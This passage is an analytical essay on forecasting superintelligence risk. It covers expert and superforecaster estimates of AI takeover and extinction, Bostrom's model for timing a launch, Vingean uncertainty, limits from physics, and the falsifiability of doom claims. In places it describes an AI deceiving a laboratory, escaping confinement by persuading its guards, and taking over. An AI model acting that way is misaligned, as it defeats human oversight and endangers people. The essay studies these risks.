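### Forecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a record of accurate forecasting. In 2022, a Forecasting Research Institute project asked AI experts, specialists in threats to human survival, and superforecasters, who do have such a record, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answers were 3 per cent for the AI experts, 4.75 per cent for the specialists and 0.38 per cent for the 88 superforecasters.

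The superforecasters' estimate is less than a tenth of the specialists'. Their forecasting record is a reason to take their estimate seriously, but it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The specialists may understand the arguments better, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

The same problem arises with a group of forecasters who predicted AI progress during 2025. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median predictions of AI's scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence that they judge the pace of AI well, but predicting test scores a year ahead has little to do with predicting whether a superintelligence would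 kill everyone.

Forecasts can also be easy to misread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The first version of the report gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. But participants had predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario fitted best. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate would have given the same answer if they expected 23 per cent of the panel to mistakenly call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after critics raised this in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

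### What named experts say

Individual experts now give higher odds over shorter periods. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, said in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought that if developers went ahead at full speed, the risk would be significantly above 10 per cent and the chance of superintelligence within the year would be perhaps one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these two figures imply a more than 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence built at that speed would take over.

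Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or soon after. His figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, and is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

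Christiano's reasoning is partly about speed, and he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he puts the risk of a takeover at nearly 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no steps to prevent it. At a constant rate, that would be about 21 per cent a year, which fits his remark about going ahead at full speed.

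Others have given similar figures for worse outcomes. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), within the next ten years according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, has long dismissed the idea that AI will threaten humanity's existence.

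These people aren't a representative sample, because a researcher who thinks AI will probably be fine rarely makes the news. But several of the people in it work at the companies building the most advanced systems, where they see more than outsiders do and have financial reasons to play down the danger.

People may disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the central ideas of AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

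### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses odds like these to advise when to launch. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing, which will kill nearly everyone now alive. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

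His simplest model compares launching now with never launching, and it favours launching at any risk of universal death below about 97 per cent. In practice people could also wait while research makes the launch safer. Waiting costs lives, because people keep dying of other causes. Let *m* be the death rate before the launch, *n* the death rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. If all three are constant, waiting longer raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk is above

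(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to death rates of 2.5 and 0.07 per cent a year. The table shows the results for these rates in this simple version of the problem.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
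| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a few years are enough, and if it hardly reduces the risk, waiting isn't worth the lives lost by delaying.

One of Bostrom's refinements makes each extra year of life count for less than the one before. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for example, the 97 per cent in the simplest model would fall to about 83 per cent. Another refinement gives extra weight to the worst off, which favours an earlier launch because the old and the sick are the least able to wait. He concludes that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers can probably learn the most about a system's safety once they have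 it to study.

The most serious objection is that the model counts only people now alive. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a failed launch would leave nobody alive. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. A ten-year delay would use up 0.001 per cent of that time, so it would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who counts future generations equally. He presents the new paper as a study of one moral view, and says in the version he posted online that he had planned to analyse the other view as well but left it out because of the paper's length.

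Life expectancy also leaves out much of what people now alive care about. Many parents would refuse a gamble with their children's lives even if it raised the family's average lifespan, and nobody has asked most people whether they want to take this one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for going faster "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom claims only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk would be acceptable, but the figure is easy to quote without that qualification.

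The model also considers too few outcomes. It includes only a very long, healthy life and the death of everyone, which leaves out everything in between and everything worse than death. If some launches led to 1,400 years of misery, and a year of misery cancelled out a year of good life, each percentage point of probability for that outcome would cancel out a point for the good one. Launching would then have to be much safer to be worthwhile. The model also assumes that only superintelligence could defeat ageing. If less powerful AI could do much of the medical research, people could delay the launch for longer with fewer deaths in the meantime.

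### The same average, very different futures

Averages hide much of what people disagree about. Suppose the best future scores 100, life much as it is now scores 50, and extinction scores 0. Anna thinks superintelligence will bring either the best future or extinction, with equal probability. Ben is sure it will change very little. Their forecasts both average 50.

Anna and Ben should make very different decisions. Research that halved the risk of extinction would raise Anna's average to 75, but Ben would see no reason to fund it. A permanent ban on superintelligence, leaving life as it is, would also score 50 for both of them. Ben wouldn't care whether there was a ban, but Anna would have to decide whether to risk extinction for a chance of paradise.

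The scale can matter more than the odds. Clara gives the best future 99 per cent, and gives 1 per cent to a future of vast suffering that she scores at −5,000. Her average is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49,

nearly the same as the others'. Anyone who heard only her probabilities would call her an optimist, but preventing that 1 per cent would more than double her average, while turning it into ordinary extinction would achieve almost as much. If she scored the suffering at −500 instead, her average would be 94. No survey of probabilities could reveal this difference, because it comes entirely from how bad she thinks the suffering would be.

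Averaging across people hides disagreement in the same way. The mean is 10 per cent if ten researchers each put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, but also if nine are sure there is no risk and the tenth is sure that everyone will die. The AI Impacts survey lies somewhere between these cases. On the first extinction question, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Researchers who all give 10 per cent may share the same uncertainty. But when some are nearly certain of disaster and others nearly certain of safety, at least one side has made a serious mistake, and it would be important to find out which.

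## What can be known in advance about a greater mind

Anyone who puts odds on what a superintelligence would do assumes that people can foresee something about a mind greater than their own. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought they could foresee very little. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded".

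### Vinge's wall

Vinge had met the problem as a writer when he tried to write about a person with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create. An author can easily make a character stronger or richer than himself, but to show a character having a brilliant idea, he has to think of the idea.

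Vinge believed that forecasters face the same difficulty. They predict technology by asking what people will want and manage to invent, and this stops working once cleverer machines do the inventing. Those machines would also design still cleverer ones, at shorter and shorter intervals. He wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

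Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster, and people can reason about it by imagining themselves in its place. For example, a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly than she did would surely find some helpful-sounding advice that led them to free her. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog experience, would ever reach a human insight. He observed that most speculation is about the weak kind. Many calculations about superintelligence are still based on it, using examples such as people thinking 10,000 times faster or a billion experts working together.

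Vinge thought we could predict some things about greater minds. He predicted that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman machines, that people could not keep such a machine confined, and that it would not be humanity's tool. If nobody could know anything about greater minds, he would have had no grounds for these predictions, and nobody would have grounds for saying whether a superintelligence would come close to the limits of physics.

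### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Under Yudkowsky's refinement, which he calls Vingean uncertainty, people can know more about a greater mind in advance. Arbital explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A beginner who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a player better than themselves. But they still knew that it would try to win, and anyone could predict that it would beat a beginner.

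A spectator could write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 and she has no idea which is best, she can give each 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She makes the same predictions about each program's next move, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage she missed, and the opponent is in more trouble than she realised. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

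Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who can't predict which turns her friend will take on the way to the airport but can predict that they will arrive.

In both examples, the observer has information that nobody has about a superintelligence. The spectator knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win and that it plays well. The rules of chess are fixed, so the game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw. The passenger knows that roads lead to the airport. If a flood had cut every road, even the best driver in the world would not arrive, and the passenger could not have inferred the flood from her skill.

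Whether a treatment for ageing exists, and how many experiments it would take to find one, are like facts about the roads. Vingean uncertainty therefore supports the prediction that a superintelligence would usually beat people in a contest that either side could win, but gives much less support to the prediction that it would achieve a particular feat nobody has achieved.

The world also lacks the fixed rules of chess. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence connected to the internet could, for example, bribe an official or exploit a software flaw, and people could not list all its possible moves.

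Not knowing a superintelligence's goal may matter less. Arbital suggests that if people found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could work out that the cables carried electricity without knowing what the machine was for. People might similarly expect a superintelligence to gather energy, because energy helps with most goals. This seems reasonable if its goals are large-scale. But people could inspect the alien machine, and recognising a power cable is easier than predicting that someone will build one.

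### Ceilings from physics

Even without knowing a mind's goals or methods, people can work out some of what it could not do. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, which argued against the idea of dangerous superintelligence, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski recalled that physicists calculated before the first atomic test whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium and release 17.7 million electronvolts, so the danger was that the reaction would sustain itself. No one had set off such a bomb, but physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that the test would not ignite the atmosphere.

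Calculations of this kind apply to any mind. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of an engine that turns heat into work. If it takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases waste heat at *T*₂, both in kelvins, the greatest share of the heat it can turn into work is

1 − *T*₂ / *T*₁.

A heat engine running between 900 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 67 per cent of its heat into work, whoever designs it. The post concludes that a superintelligence would need an energy industry much like ours, with power from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and that its inventions might look familiar.

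The post's other evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying any human games. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and its developers found many human concepts inside its neural network. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games to another program. A commenter on the post points out that go, which has far more possible positions than chess, seems to fit the pattern less well. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with a highly effective move in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The best solutions may look stranger in tasks with more options, and the physical world has more options than go.

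The post also estimates that AlphaZero would lose about 2,000 rating points without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably beat it. Playing without a queen, the chess engine Leela has since drawn a very fast match against Nakamura. The estimate may hold for slow games, but it came from a rule of thumb about the value of a pawn, which is much less reliable than a law of physics. How far to trust a claim that a superintelligence could not do something depends partly on which of these it rests on.

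### Floors from engineering

Exploratory engineering can set a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. If ordinary experts could build something by a known method, a more capable mind with the same resources could build it too.

JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI propose to do this systematically, in three steps. The researcher first chooses a technology and defines it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. She then makes assumptions about the AI, for example that each copy of the AI can do any job a remote worker can and needs one H100 chip (a processor widely used for AI) to run. She also has to specify how many copies there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. Finally, she estimates how long the copies would take to develop the technology,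 or what resources they would need.

We can estimate the least a superintelligent AI could do from what human-level AIs could do, without having to imagine a superior mind. Suppose that a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years. Then a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if nobody can predict how. Economists already reason this way when they calculate how growth would change if AI merely matched human workers.

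The method can also show what limits a project. In the example of the discovery that took 20 experiments, a billion experts might do the thinking almost instantly, but the experiments would still take five years. It is then useful to ask whether a better mind could make the discovery with fewer or shorter experiments, which is much easier to investigate than whether a superintelligence could do anything.

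If a billion experts could develop the technology, a superintelligence could too, provided it had the same laboratories, materials and freedom to act, and a reason to use them. But if the experts could not, a superintelligence still might. Denain and Ho know of only one public study that does what they propose, Binder's calculation of how fast robots could expand solar power.

### How good is the record?

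Denain and Ho give two examples of exploratory engineering that worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *v*, and its mass falls from *M* to *m* as it burns its fuel, its speed increases by

*v* ln (*M* / *m*).

Reaching orbit takes roughly 9 kilometres a second. A modern engine burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen expels exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second, so each tonne that reaches orbit requires about 8 tonnes at take-off. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at perhaps 0.8 kilometres a second, so each tonne would require about 77,000. Long before anyone could build the engine, Tsiolkovsky could therefore see that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not.

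The second example is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals around the world. He made it about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched. Clarke could calculate the height of the orbit from Newton's laws. But he also expected the relay stations to have crews, a mistake he could not have discovered from physics.

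Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if the failures were visible too. Two successes would look just as impressive whether they came from four attempts or 400. Some proposals, such as Drexler's factory, remain undecided for decades.

Broader forecasting records are mixed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. On superintelligence itself, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman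 intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still come true.

Unlike these forecasts, exploratory engineering doesn't need a deadline. Denain and Ho argue that it is easier to show that a technology has a plausible route than to say when it will exist. That is probably right, but it limits what the method can support. Tsiolkovsky's equation was good evidence that space travel was possible, but it gave no reason to expect it in 41 years rather than 10 or 100.

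### Why ageing stays undecided

Comparing four feats shows why, as Genewein and colleagues concede, the known limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

| Feat | Does known physics forbid it? | Has anyone worked out a route? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message faster than light | Yes | No |
| Launching probes to other galaxies | No | Yes, in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations |
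| Doubling solar power in weeks | No | Yes, in Binder's design |
| Reversing ageing | No | No |

A worked-out design can still fail, but people can check it. No physical law rules out a treatment for ageing, but nobody has a design for one that could be checked. The same is largely true of many of the feats that matter most to people, especially in medicine.

More theory might not help, because proofs that a problem is hard seldom rule out a good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues note that researchers know little about how to prove that a problem has no such solution.

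They compare the problem to compressing a computer file. A short program may be able to reproduce the file roughly, and a longer one exactly. In general, nobody can work out how good the best rough copy of each length will be without running the programs. If many practical problems are like this, the only way to learn whether a good approximate solution exists is to find one. The comparison is suggestive, but it is about files in general, and a particular problem may have a structure that makes it easier to judge.

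Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend measuring AI systems and extrapolating from the results. Researchers have often accurately predicted the performance of large models from smaller models of the same family, though the method has failed in other cases. It also needs a series of scores. Tests can show an AI improving at biology questions year after year, but nobody has even partly reversed ageing, so no such series exists for that task.

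### Can anything count against the claim?

Critics complain that whatever obstacle someone names, believers in superintelligence can reply that a far cleverer mind would find a way round it that people can't imagine. Cegłowski makes the related complaint that the subject is "completely inaccessible to experiment" with present technology. He thinks people build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles and then trust their conclusions too much.

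In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its predictions cover only future superintelligence, not earlier systems. They mainly criticize the theory that trained AIs will have alien motives, but the same standard applies to claims about capability.

Probability theory shows what is wrong with an answer to everything. When a result comes in, the odds that a claim is true change by this factor:

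(chance of the result if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of the result if it is false).

Suppose an AI laboratory tries to develop a new molecular tool within a year. Someone gives it an 80 per cent chance of success if the near-term version is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Success should double her odds on the near-term version, and failure should cut them by two-thirds. If she would explain away a failure by saying that the AI was not yet capable enough, she is treating failure as about equally likely whether the near-term version is true or false. The same then holds for success, so it can't raise her confidence. Anyone who counts AI's successes as evidence for the claim must therefore count its failures as evidence against it.

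The three versions of the claim differ in how far they can be tested. The near-term version has a deadline, so it would clearly be false if a superintelligence existed and missed that deadline. Some of its premises can be tested sooner, for instance by counting how many experiments AI systems need. The eventual version has no deadline, so its defenders can always ask for more time. The in-principle version would fail for a particular feat if someone showed that the laws of physics forbid that feat.

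A claim that is hard to test may still be true. The opposite claim, that no superintelligence could ever reverse ageing, is just as hard to test. Both sides therefore have reason to be less confident, especially people who are nearly certain.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, replies to a broader version of the complaint. Cegłowski compares believers to visitors in funny robes who argue brilliantly that a UFO is coming, and he thinks one should distrust such people however good their arguments sound. MIRI answers that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost, so a flying machine should be judged by its engineering. This is a good reply where there is some engineering to examine, as there is for solar power. Cegłowski's caution is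 more reasonable for a feat that no one has proposed a way to achieve, because there is little else to go on.

They also disagree about what a clever mind could get others to do. Cegłowski says that even Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. MIRI replies that people are easier to persuade than cats, and that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. That answers the example, but with ordinary methods that people can already evaluate. Believers make a stronger case when they point to such methods than when they appeal to unimaginable ones.

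### The pull of a good story

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could not happen without the first group's. AI researchers made a similar mistake in the AI Impacts survey, giving higher estimates of the chance of extinction when the question named a cause.

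The same error can affect a story in which a superintelligence invents a particular machine, deceives a particular laboratory and then takes over. The probabilities of its steps multiply, like those of the five premises in the near-term version, so a story with six steps that are each 70 per cent likely has a 12 per cent chance of coming true.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument doesn't depend on any particular story. If there are ten independent routes to the same result, and each has a 12 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 72 per cent. But real routes often share steps. If all ten require a human laboratory to cooperate, and the chance of that is 30 per cent, the total can't be higher than 30 per cent. Looking for steps that every route needs is therefore more useful than adding more routes.

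### Who gains from speculation

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that speculation about superintelligence persists partly because it is useful to the AI industry. According to Grba, grand promises and frightening warnings both attract money and attention, and both distract from the harm AI does now. When leading companies warn of dangerous AI, they can also argue that only companies like themselves should be allowed to build it. Grba adds that superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their predictions against.

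It is reasonable to suspect a financial motive, since Amodei's prediction that cancer would soon be a relic of the past appeared in a video for investors. But that motive doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Sceptics can have interests too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, and in their essay they answer critics who say their work will destroy the world.

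A stake in the outcome is a good reason to discount someone's judgement, but a much weaker reason to discount a calculation that others can repeat. If Binder's solar design contains a mistake, another engineer can find it whether or not Binder has money in solar panels. Similarly, the objection about unique events weakens forecasts based on past cases, but the physicists who checked whether the atmosphere would burn did so without any past cases.

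### Physics nobody knows yet

Calculations can go wrong when the physics is incomplete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have lasted longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin was right that energy is conserved, but he didn't know about nuclear fusion.

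His mistake suggests that limits based on well-tested general laws, such as the conservation of energy or the speed of light, are much more trustworthy than limits that depend on a complete list of energy sources, materials or methods, because the list may be missing something. Cegłowski gives a similar example. Alchemists tried to turn other metals into gold by chemistry, which still can't be done. Nuclear physics made it possible, along with the atomic bomb, which no alchemist had thought to look for.

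New physics can also rule out things that seemed possible. Under Newton's laws, which set no maximum speed, a traveller with enough fuel could go as fast as she liked. Relativity showed that she could never reach the speed of light. A superintelligence's discoveries might likewise reveal new limits on what it could do, as well as adding to its powers.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that better physics very likely won't overturn laws already known. New theories usually agree with old ones wherever people had tested the old ones carefully. For example, Greek philosophers thought the Earth was a sphere, and Newton later corrected this to a slightly flattened one. Physicists still can't explain dark matter or combine gravity with quantum mechanics. But the missing physics seems to affect ordinary matter very weakly or only in extreme conditions,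 because otherwise experiments would probably have revealed it. It is therefore unlikely to lead to useful machines in the near future, though nobody can rule that out.

Most of the feats people argue about don't need new physics. As far as anyone knows, ageing, fusion power and molecular machines all follow known physical laws. The difficulty is working out what those laws allow.

### Evidence to watch for

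Different findings bear on different versions of the claim.

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-principle | Someone demonstrates more of the steps a feat requires | Someone proves that a law of physics forbids a step |
| Eventual | AI finds routes to feats that experts had given up on | Long searches by ever-better AI stop finding anything new |
| Near-term | AI gets from a design to a working product with far fewer tests | Much better AI hardly shortens the time to a working product |

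A new mathematical proof by AI supports the premises that minds can exceed ours and that greater intelligence yields new knowledge, at least in mathematics. To judge the near-term version of the claim, it would be more useful to know how many rounds of testing an AI needs to produce a working molecular tool or treatment, how long each round takes, and whether both numbers fall as models improve.

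The eventual version of the claim depends more on whether AI can form new ideas. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "abstraction barrier" that would confine systems trained on human writing to human concepts. They doubt that a present-day model trained only on writing from before Newton could have derived general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

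Developers could test whether AI can go beyond the ideas people give it by training a model only on texts from before a chosen date, though there may be too few old texts to train a strong one. A success would be good evidence that it can. A failure would be harder to interpret, because large groups of AIs might still outperform people by combining existing ideas, and an AI with its own laboratory might learn new concepts from its experiments.
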